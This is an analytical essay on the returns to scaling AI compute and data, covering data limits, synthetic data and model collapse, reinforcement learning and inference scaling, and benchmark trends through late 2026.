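For a while, masked diffusion language models seemed to make much better use of repeated text than models that predict the next token. Training hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model learns to fill them in from the text on both sides. Each pass hides different tokens, so repeating the same text gives the model a new prediction task.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary autoregressive models on 25 to 100 million tokens. On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. For diffusion models, repeated text remained almost as good as fresh text for about 100 epochs. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super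 Data Learners*, found that a diffusion model trained on half a billion unique tokens matched an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion.

Both comparisons gave the ordinary models little protection against overfitting. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the test on 100 million tokens with networks of 257 million parameters. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had the lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. The diffusion figure is only an upper bound on that model's true loss, so it is uncertain which model did better, but the large gap had disappeared. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise attributes the advantage mainly to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that ordinary models can match it with other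 safeguards against overfitting.

Hiding tokens still has some benefit of its own. When Xu and colleagues added it to the training of ordinary models that already had strong weight decay, the models improved about as much as they would have with 1.3 times as much text.

### How much text there is

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), the first estimate from the research group Epoch AI, projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The group's later paper, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), put the stock of usable public text much higher, at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). It gave an 80% chance that developers would first use all of that text between 2026 and 2032.

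The estimate changed partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved better for training than collections such as books and scientific papers, which made the stock of good text about five times as large. Muennighoff and colleagues had also shown that models can learn from repeated text, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five. The 300 trillion already includes this gain, so multiplying it by four for repeated passes would count the gain twice.

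The stock would be enough for an efficient training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a size that Villalobos and colleagues expected runs to reach in 2028. Developers who train smaller models on extra text, to make them cheaper to run, would use up the stock earlier. The shortage has not yet shown up as a slowdown at OpenAI, whose pretraining loss on code fell faster in 2026 than in previous years.

Networks would keep improving for a while after the text ran out. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger networks alone could yield roughly as much improvement as a hundredfold increase in compute does when text is plentiful. After that, the gains would level off.

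### Finding or making more data

Some text outside the public web is for sale. In July 2026, the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 reported in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* that AI companies were buying old books in orders of 1,000 to a million copies, and that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. But a million different books of 75,000 words contain only about 100 billion tokens, one three-thousandth of the public stock of text, so such purchases make more sense as a way to improve the quality of training data than to increase its quantity.

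Better selection can make the existing supply of data more useful. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly when the original collection was noisy. In tests by Ni and colleagues, models trained on higher-quality text did better on benchmarks, but training on medium-quality text gave the lowest loss on new text. Loss alone can therefore understate the benefit of better data.

Data quality may also explain much of the progress credited to better algorithms. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would bring a millionfold gain in efficiency, yet the two designs are fairly similar. The essay suggests that better data accounts for a large part of the difference.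 It also considers whether a few design changes, such as the move from LSTMs to transformers, save more compute at larger scales, but the evidence does not yet distinguish between the two explanations.

Developers can also train on other kinds of data. Muennighoff and colleagues mixed Python code into ordinary text and found that this could double the effective amount of training data, even for tasks that involved no code. Images and video are plentiful too. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as about 30 tokens, so a billion hours would come to roughly 100 trillion tokens. Researchers are much less certain about how much video improves a model's use of language than about how much video exists.

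Developers can use compute to produce more training text by having a model generate it, which is called synthetic data. Kim and colleagues trained a network with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens of text and had it write new text. They then trained a fresh network of the same size on a mixture of the new and original text. The second network did better than the first, and about as well as the projected limit for a single network of any size trained on the original text alone. Since the first network had learned only from the original text, the gain came from using that text more thoroughly. Kim and colleagues suggest that the process works like averaging two networks.

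New information has to come from another source, such as a test of whether an answer is right. Leela's network learned chess from games against itself, and the rules determined who had won, so more compute produced more useful data. Computer programs and mathematical proofs allow similar checks. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues judged that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as these. Most subjects that people write about have no such automatic test. According to the Epoch AI essay, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments in which models practise tasks by reinforcement learning.

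### Model collapse

Critics of synthetic data argue that models trained on the output of other models get worse with each generation, an effect that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in *Nature* in 2024 and called model collapse. Suppose an expression appears once in every million sentences, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million sentences. There is a 37% chance that the expression appears in none of them. If it is missing, a new model trained only on those sentences can't learn it, and neither can any later model in the chain. Rare facts and styles disappear first, and the output drifts towards the average.

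The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that more than a third of the web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship. Developers who collect new pages without checking them will therefore train partly on the output of earlier models.

However, collapse depends on synthetic text replacing the original. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models did not collapse when each generation's output was added to the human text instead of replacing it. Kim and colleagues also avoided collapse by mixing real and generated text, though they tested only one generation of small networks. Developers can keep text they collected before 2022 and discard generated answers that fail a test. Model collapse is therefore a strong reason to keep human text and filter new pages, but it does not show that synthetic data is useless. It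 also makes the growth of the web a less reliable measure of the growth of useful data.

### The exchange rate between compute and data

A second pass over the same text takes as much compute as training on an equal amount of fresh text, and it is worth nearly as much. The next few repeats are also worthwhile, but after that, further gains take much more compute. Judging by the settings that Kim and colleagues report, training their five large networks took about ten times as much compute as training the single one. This raised the value of their text from 2.09 to 3.75 times its actual amount. They estimate that these methods could not raise it above 5.17 times with any amount of compute.

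The best balance depends on the price of data. Bryant and Liu worked out an example with a fixed budget. When each token costs as much as 10¹⁰ FLOP, which they take as typical of web text, the best plan is to spend 12% of the budget on data and make about three passes. At a thousand times that price, as for examples written by experts, it is to spend 86% on data and make 1,250 passes with a network a twentieth of the size. This trend is plausible, but they chose the overfitting constants for illustration, and their formula counts repeated examples in full as training. Chai and Xiong's measurements do not support anything close to 1,250 passes over ordinary text.

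If compute grows fourfold a year, making the existing text go 5.17 times as far would postpone the shortage by only about two years and four months. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, the amount of text should grow with the square root of compute, so the need for text would double every year. A longer delay would require new sources of data or further improvements in method.

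## Compute spent after pretraining

Developers who run short of new text can still spend compute on a language model after pretraining. They can train it further by reinforcement learning or spend more inference compute, the compute a trained model uses when it runs. With more inference compute, the model can reason for longer before it answers, make many attempts at the same task, or work with copies of itself.

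### Longer reasoning

Until recently, language models could make little use of extra inference compute. In 2021 Yudkowsky told Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, that he expected AI to scale faster than human brains had, partly because people could "just run more and more of it". Ngo replied that it was "pretty difficult to throw more compute at neural networks at runtime". Yudkowsky answered that people would probably invent better versions of any architecture with this weakness.

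Ngo's description fitted the language models of the time. A transformer does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, so a model that answered immediately used no more compute on a hard question than on an easy one. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often using thousands of tokens. Each token becomes input for the ones after it, so the model can build on intermediate results and abandon an approach that fails.

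OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and published a chart of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high school students. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that accuracy rose with the logarithm of compute, both in training and at inference.

Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates from the chart that a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Ord found similar gains for Anthropic's first reasoning model and on some other tests, though some combinations of model and test level off below 80% or improve more slowly. A language model with frozen parameters can now gain from extra compute, as a chess engine does when it searches for longer.

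Reinforcement learning made this possible by teaching models to use long reasoning productively. Ord estimates that the first round added only about 1% to the cost of training. But the best results could require 30 times as much reasoning, which the developer pays for every time someone asks a question.

### An upper limit that depends on the method

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) measured how performance grows with this kind of training. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). Most used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems, including 1,000 held out for testing.

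For each problem, the model writes 16 answers and a program checks them. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that problem. As it masters the problems, it learns from fewer of them. More compute in these experiments meant more passes through the same problems.

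Khatri and colleagues found that the share of test problems solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the score at the start. A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For their best method, B was about 2, which means the model has made 10% of its gain at a third of M, 90% at three times M, and 99% at ten times M, so another tenfold increase can add no more than the last 1%.

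The pretraining formula also has a limit, the irreducible loss, but approaches it much more slowly. With an exponent of 0.15, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss. On the S-shaped curve, most of the gain comes within one or two tenfold increases. The two formulas also describe different experiments. Developers who follow the pretraining law enlarge the network and its data as compute grows, while Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the problems fixed during each run.

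The ceiling depended on the method. The program that wrote the answers and the program that updated the parameters computed slightly different probabilities. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Across repeated runs, the error on such estimates was about two percentage points. Some methods that were ahead at small budgets had lower ceilings. The methods also interact. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined all their improvements, removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model.

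Larger batches of problems also raised the ceiling. So did letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, although the longer answers slowed its early progress. A much larger model did better than the small one while using a sixth as much compute for reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, the gains from more compute eventually stop if the model, problems and method stay fixed. If the fitted ceiling is right, no amount of compute would have taken the less precise version much past 52%. Developers can keep improving the model, but only by changing something other than the length of training.

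### Straight lines and S-shaped curves

Companies often report that reinforcement learning gives steady gains with no sign of a ceiling. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), accuracy on the training tasks rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training steps, and accuracy on unseen tasks also rises smoothly. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes similar straight-line gains over many thousands of steps.

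These reports are compatible with an S-shaped curve, because its middle section is almost straight. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and the two fits were hardly distinguishable. They then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The run trained on mathematics and code began to level off, so its scores fell below the straight line's predictions.

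Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did not try to estimate ceilings for most of their runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, because only very long runs reveal them. A straight line is therefore weak evidence that a ceiling is far away. The line must also flatten eventually, since no score can exceed 100%. Microsoft's model already scores 97.0% on the 2025 AIME problems. A curve that flattens near that score shows that the test leaves little room for improvement, whereas one that flattens at 61% shows a limit of the model, the method or the training problems.

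### What reinforcement learning costs

Ord argues that further gains will become too expensive for developers before performance reaches any ceiling. On OpenAI's chart for o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute achieves the same gain. A later chart, which includes o3, supports the reinforcement learning estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

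The early gains required little extra compute because developers had used so little for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once it takes as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI published a chart in July 2025 suggesting that reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 had taken as much compute as pretraining.

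Each numbered GPT model has usually used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Earlier studies suggest that matching the resulting improvement through inference would take roughly a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so Ord estimates that it would take a millionfold increase. For Grok 4, that would mean building five new data centres for every graphics processor in the existing one and using five years of the world's electricity.

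The straight lines from Meta and Microsoft are consistent with Ord's argument, which assumes steady gains for each tenfold increase in compute and concerns how much compute those gains require. Neither company says how much pretraining would have achieved the same improvement. But the ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute needed for the same gain is less fixed than Ord's rule suggests. Khatri and colleagues raised the performance ceiling with better methods, and larger models needed less reinforcement learning to reach a given score.

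Shen and colleagues found that pretraining also changes the return on reinforcement learning. They trained small language models on records of human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with longer pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning, and they saw the same pattern in a test with a mathematics model. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. These models are tiny by commercial standards, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones. The results suggest that developers with bigger budgets should spend a larger share on reinforcement learning, whereas Ord expected them to get little more from it.

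### Training against search in Hex

For one of the earlier studies behind Ord's estimate, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play the board game Hex, using AlphaZero's method of self-play combined with search. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones used boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The program MoHex can play perfectly at these sizes, so Jones could measure how far each network fell short of perfect play.

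Performance followed an S-shaped curve on every board. At first, the network played no better than a random player. As the curve rose, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, and a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. The curve then flattened at perfect play. On a 9 × 9 board, reaching that level took just under three hours of training on one graphics card. After that, more training or search could not improve play.

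A larger board made extra compute useful again. Each step up in board size raised the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold. If that trend continued, an 11 × 11 board would need about 49 times as much compute as a 9 × 9 board. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar gains from compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

Jones also varied how many positions the networks examined before each move, from 1 to 512. A network trained with ten times the compute could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the search compute. Jones had thought of search as using much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. But the network is trained only once, while the search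 is repeated at every move.

All the training in this experiment was reinforcement learning. In Hex, increasing training tenfold had the same effect as increasing inference compute about 15-fold, compared with about threefold in Ord's analysis of OpenAI's models, so the ratio depends on the task and the system. Jones's figures imply that a hundredfold increase in training is equivalent to about 225 times the search, rather than 1,000. Using 225 in Ord's calculation lowers the millionfold increase to about 50,000-fold, which is still far too expensive.

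### Repeated attempts

Jones noticed that a simple lottery would give the same two-thirds result. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as much compute as its opponent then wins two-thirds of the time.

Language models can use inference compute in the same way. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

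1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 45 attempts all fail with probability 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%, so the chance of at least one success is about 90%. Another 45 attempts raise that chance only to 99%.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 460 | 919 |

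A user who can recognise a success can stop at the first one. If each attempt costs $1 and has a 5% chance of success, a user willing to pay for up to 45 attempts would spend about $18 on average.

To get this benefit, the user needs a reliable way to tell which attempt succeeded. About two of 45 attempts will be correct, and choosing one at random succeeds only 5% of the time. Taking the most common answer helps if the model's errors are scattered, but fails if the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the right answer.

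An unreliable checker also limits the gain. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 attempts are correct, and a checker accepts all of them but also 5% of the wrong ones. It then accepts about 48 wrong answers, so an accepted answer is right only 51% of the time. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers, that rises to 84%. Further attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but they do not make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

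Average success rates can also be misleading. A model that solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time will solve about 90 of them if it gets 45 attempts at each. A model that always solves five of the problems and never solves the other 95 has the same average, but it will still solve only five after 45 attempts at each.

Reinforcement learning can move a model towards the second pattern. Cheng and colleagues often found that it raised the success rate on the first attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. The trained model concentrated on fewer ways of solving each problem, so it could lose an approach that occasionally worked. But sometimes both rates rose. On a planning task called BoxNet, success went from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. Shen and colleagues likewise found that on hard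 chess puzzles, reinforcement learning could bring out correct moves that the model had hardly ever made before.

### Teams of agents and two attacks on ciphers

Several copies of a model can also work on a problem together and share what they find. Meta reports that agents working in parallel did better than a single agent that reasoned for longer, with a similar waiting time. But ten agents use about ten times as much compute in a minute as one agent does, so Meta's comparison shows that teams save time, but not that they use compute more efficiently.

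Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports the cost of two searches of this kind. In the first, agents running the model Claude Mythos Preview looked for weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years. The agents found a way to exploit a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had used before. For the smallest version, this cut the estimated work of breaking a key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for access to the model. One researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, gave occasional guidance.

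Having more than one agent seems to have mattered. Two agents started on the key idea. One rejected it too early, but the other found how to make it work, and they agreed on the attack after exchanging messages.

The second search also cost about $100,000, and the model wrote a billion tokens. The target was a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The model found an attack 200 to 800 times as fast as the previous best, though the attack is still far from practical. Finding it took human guidance as well as compute. The first runs ended with the model writing that AES was too hard, and a researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for something new.

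The two results show how useful it is to be able to test an answer directly. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it to see whether it recovers a key. Nobody can run the AES attack at full scale, so after the model developed it in about a week, two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

Anthropic describes these as its strongest attacks so far and does not say how many searches found nothing. If one search in 20 succeeded, each success would cost about $2 million.

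### Where longer reasoning helps little

Some errors remain however long a model reasons. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in groups of four similar versions. In the strictest scoring, a model passes a group only if it answers every version correctly four times in a row. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average passed only 86% of the groups.

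Longer reasoning helped much more with mathematical and rule-following questions than with visual ones. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was switched from its low reasoning setting to its high one, the share of mathematical and rule-following groups it passed rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, while the share of visual groups rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Across the 18 models, about 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. If the network misses a mug when it processes the picture, reasoning about the mugs it did find will not correct the count.

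Repeating the question may not help either. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try and 97.9% correctly at least once in four tries. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be close to 100%, so the model must fail on the same few questions almost every time. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, so the results reflect performance on known weak spots rather than in everyday use.

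Scores on the visual questions have risen much more from newer models than from longer reasoning. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 73.9% of the visual groups and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90.2%.

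## What a lower error is worth

On OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The probability a model typically gives to the correct next token has therefore risen only from about 40% to about 47% in more than three years. But overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports Pachocki's statement that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

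The loss is an average over all tokens, and a few tokens can matter far more than the rest. Suppose a program of 1,000 tokens contains one comparison that must be "less than" rather than "less than or equal to". If a model raises the probability of the right choice from 50% to 99%, its average loss on the program falls by only 0.0007, but the program works nearly every time instead of half the time.

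The loss can also fall in ways that no user would notice. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 tokens are a standard copyright notice. A model that raises the probability of each of these from 90% to 99.9% lowers its average loss by 0.005, about seven times as much as in the first case, but the program works no better. Raschka points out that the loss measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well the two correlate.

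### Tasks with a near ceiling

The value of a lower error rate depends first on how much room the task leaves for improvement. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues reported a network that misread fewer than 1% of the 10,000 test digits in MNIST. By 2012 the best system misread about 23 of them. Some of the remaining digits are so badly written that people disagree about what they are. Like the payroll department, a bank that reads cheques with such a network needs enough hardware to keep up with the cheques, but it would gain almost nothing from a larger network.

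Transcription of clear speech has little room left for improvement. On LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading books aloud, a 2015 Baidu system got 5.3% of the words wrong in the cleaner recordings, slightly fewer than human transcribers did. By 2020, Google researchers had reduced the error rate to 1.4%. Halving that would save a reader about one correction in every 140 words. There is more to gain on recordings made in noisy rooms or with people talking over each other.

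Neural networks, like conventional software, level off when a task leaves little room for improvement. Many everyday uses of chatbots, such as correcting spelling, are probably close to that point.

Research, large software projects and business strategy have no known best result. A better programmer can take on a bigger program, and a better researcher can work on a harder problem. These harder tasks leave more room to improve, as happened when Jones moved from a small Hex board to a larger one. More capable networks are worth paying for mainly on tasks like these.

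### A projection from 2020

Neil Thompson, who later led the study of chess and weather forecasting, had already tried to estimate when neural networks would become too expensive to improve. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), he and three colleagues collected results from more than a thousand papers on image recognition, translation and other tasks. They argued that halving the error should in theory take at least 16 times the compute, and found that in practice it had taken far more. The best networks at the time misclassified about 11.5% of ImageNet photographs, and one projection put the cost of reaching 5% with existing methods at around $100 billion. They concluded that progress would soon become unaffordable unless researchers found much more efficient methods.

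The warning has held up well for ImageNet itself. By 2023 the best published networks still had an error of around 9%. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong, so a network that named every object correctly would still be marked wrong on some images. That left little room for measurable improvement, so there was not much reason to spend $100 billion on lowering the error further.

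The projection was much less accurate for deep learning in general. Developers turned to language models, whose tasks had far more room for improvement, and spent much more on them than anyone had spent on image recognition. They also found the more efficient methods that Thompson and his co-authors had called for. The projection allowed for such changes, because it estimated the cost of continuing with the methods of 2020.

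### Ord's case that the returns are poor

In *The Scaling Paradox*, a January 2025 essay from Forethought, Ord argues that the curves that impressed the industry are evidence of poor returns. He starts from Kaplan and colleagues' law for compute and defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Compute must then grow as the 20th power of accuracy. In practical algorithms, the power is rarely higher than three, and a method whose compute needs grew this quickly would normally count as a failure.

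The GPT series shows a similar pattern. By Ord's figures, GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, GPT-3 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 2 × 10²⁵, so each noticeable improvement took about 70 times as much compute as the last. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by about two thirds each year. Ord replies that this only lowers the starting amount, because the next improvement still multiplies that amount by the same factor.

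On this view, progress has looked fast because training compute grew exponentially, rising about fourfold a year. At that rate, a seventyfold increase takes about three years, roughly the time between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Improvements therefore came at regular intervals, even though each one required 70 times as much compute as the one before.

The figure of 20 comes from the total loss, which includes the irreducible part. If accuracy is instead defined as the reciprocal of the reducible loss, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies a power of about 6.5. Ord also reads the bend in their curve as a sign that returns are even worse than a power law, but the same bend would also appear as the loss approached its irreducible level. With these corrections, the returns are still poor, but much less so than a 20th power suggests.

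Ord's comparison with impractical algorithms would also make weather forecasting a failure, although weather services still find bigger machines worth buying.

It is less certain that better algorithms leave the shape of the curve unchanged. Hestness and colleagues found that they did for translation, but Epoch AI describes newer experiments in which a modern transformer had a steeper curve than an LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Those are tiny training runs, and it is uncertain whether the gap continues to widen in large ones.

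Ord himself gives the most important reply, that value may rise much faster than any technical score. He notes that if financial returns grew proportionally faster than spending, a few companies would each invest as much as they could. A company could then accept everything he says about the loss and still be right to build a larger model.

### Reliability over long tasks

Value might rise faster than scores partly because errors accumulate. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time.

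| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Improving a model from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step can add far more value on a long task than a test of single steps would suggest. Suppose a finished 100-step task is worth $100 to an employer and a failed attempt costs $60 to find and repair. At 99% per step, the model is worth almost nothing, because the gains from its successes roughly equal the losses from its failures. At 99.9%, it is worth about $85 a task. Improving again to 99.99% adds only about $14, because the value can't exceed $100 a task, so most further value has to come from longer tasks.

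The calculation assumes that each step is equally risky and that nobody notices a mistake in time to fix it. Real agents can test their work and go back to correct it. An agent that catches nine out of ten of its mistakes does as well as one that makes a tenth as many. But if a task contains one step that the model can never do, it will fail the task however accurate it is on the other 99.

There is some evidence that a model's risk of failure is roughly constant for each minute a person would need to do the task. In 2025 METR compared models' success on software tasks with the time the tasks would take a skilled person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed half of the tasks that took a person a little under an hour, and 80% of those that took about 15 minutes. If the risk per minute were constant, it would complete 80% of tasks that took just under 20 minutes.

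However, compounding doesn't reduce the compute needed to lower the error. In the table, cutting errors per step tenfold lets a model do tasks ten times as long with the same success rate. If errors per step fell at the same rate as the reducible loss does under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, that cut would take about three million times as much compute. METR found that the length of tasks models could do had been doubling about every seven months, or growing tenfold in about two years. Training compute grew perhaps fifteenfold in that time. Nobody knows exactly how loss translates into errors per step, but on these numbers most of the increase in task length must have come from something other than scale, such as reinforcement learning and better ways of catching mistakes.

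### How quickly the tests fill up

Researchers mostly judge ability by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. Scores can't exceed 100%, even if ability in the field has no such limit. On the 57-subject exam used to test Chinchilla, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 about 86% in 2023. After that, the exam could measure little further improvement, partly because some of the official answers are wrong.

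Scores on more recent tests have approached the maximum faster. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

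ARC-AGI-3 is harder for machines because it puts the solver into small interactive games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% with the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka". The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores comes from the software around the network, so a pretraining curve would not show it.

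Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index to track progress after models approach the maximum score on individual tests. The method estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to difficulty. Equal steps in ability might raise a score from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. A model near the maximum score on one benchmark can therefore still move up the index through its results on harder ones.

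The first reasoning model in Epoch AI's series, o1-mini, scored about 137 in September 2024. The leading score then rose by about 14 points a year, against 6 for models that do not reason at length. At that rate it would have reached about 167 in early November 2026. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169. A later Epoch AI article, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models.

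These figures rule out a general levelling-off so far. They cannot show whether returns are rising or falling in value, because the assumed S-shaped curve determines which steps on the index count as equal. Ten points near the top of the index could be worth much more or much less to a user than ten points near the bottom.

### Whether GPT models levelled off

Yudkowsky suspected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that GPT-type models would level off not far beyond GPT-3. GPT-4 was the next model in the series, so it is the natural place to look for a plateau.

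OpenAI's pretraining loss barely fell between GPT-4, at 0.91, and GPT-4o, at 0.904, which followed about a year later. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years after GPT-4. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a loss of 0.876, so scale still lowered the loss when OpenAI tried it, though not by much.

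The suspicion seemed right for about three years about models trained only to predict text. But by the end of 2024 it had proved wrong about what developers could build on top of such models, when o1 did far better than GPT-4o with the same pretraining loss. Pretraining also began to improve again in 2026, starting with GPT-5.3.

The shape of the plateau is in some doubt. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI admits the sample of unseen code is small.

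A clean test of Yudkowsky's idea would be to train a network with GPT-4's methods and hundreds of times its compute, but nobody is known to have done this. The improvement in 2026 shows that GPT-type networks can get much better at predicting text, but not that they would have done so without new methods.

### The exchange over perplexity

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity, another way of stating the loss, to compare their models and set shared safety limits. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. On OpenAI's code, perplexity fell from about 2.5 for GPT-4 to 2.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Pachocki regards the methods of modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from one process, training a network to predict or compress a very large body of data.

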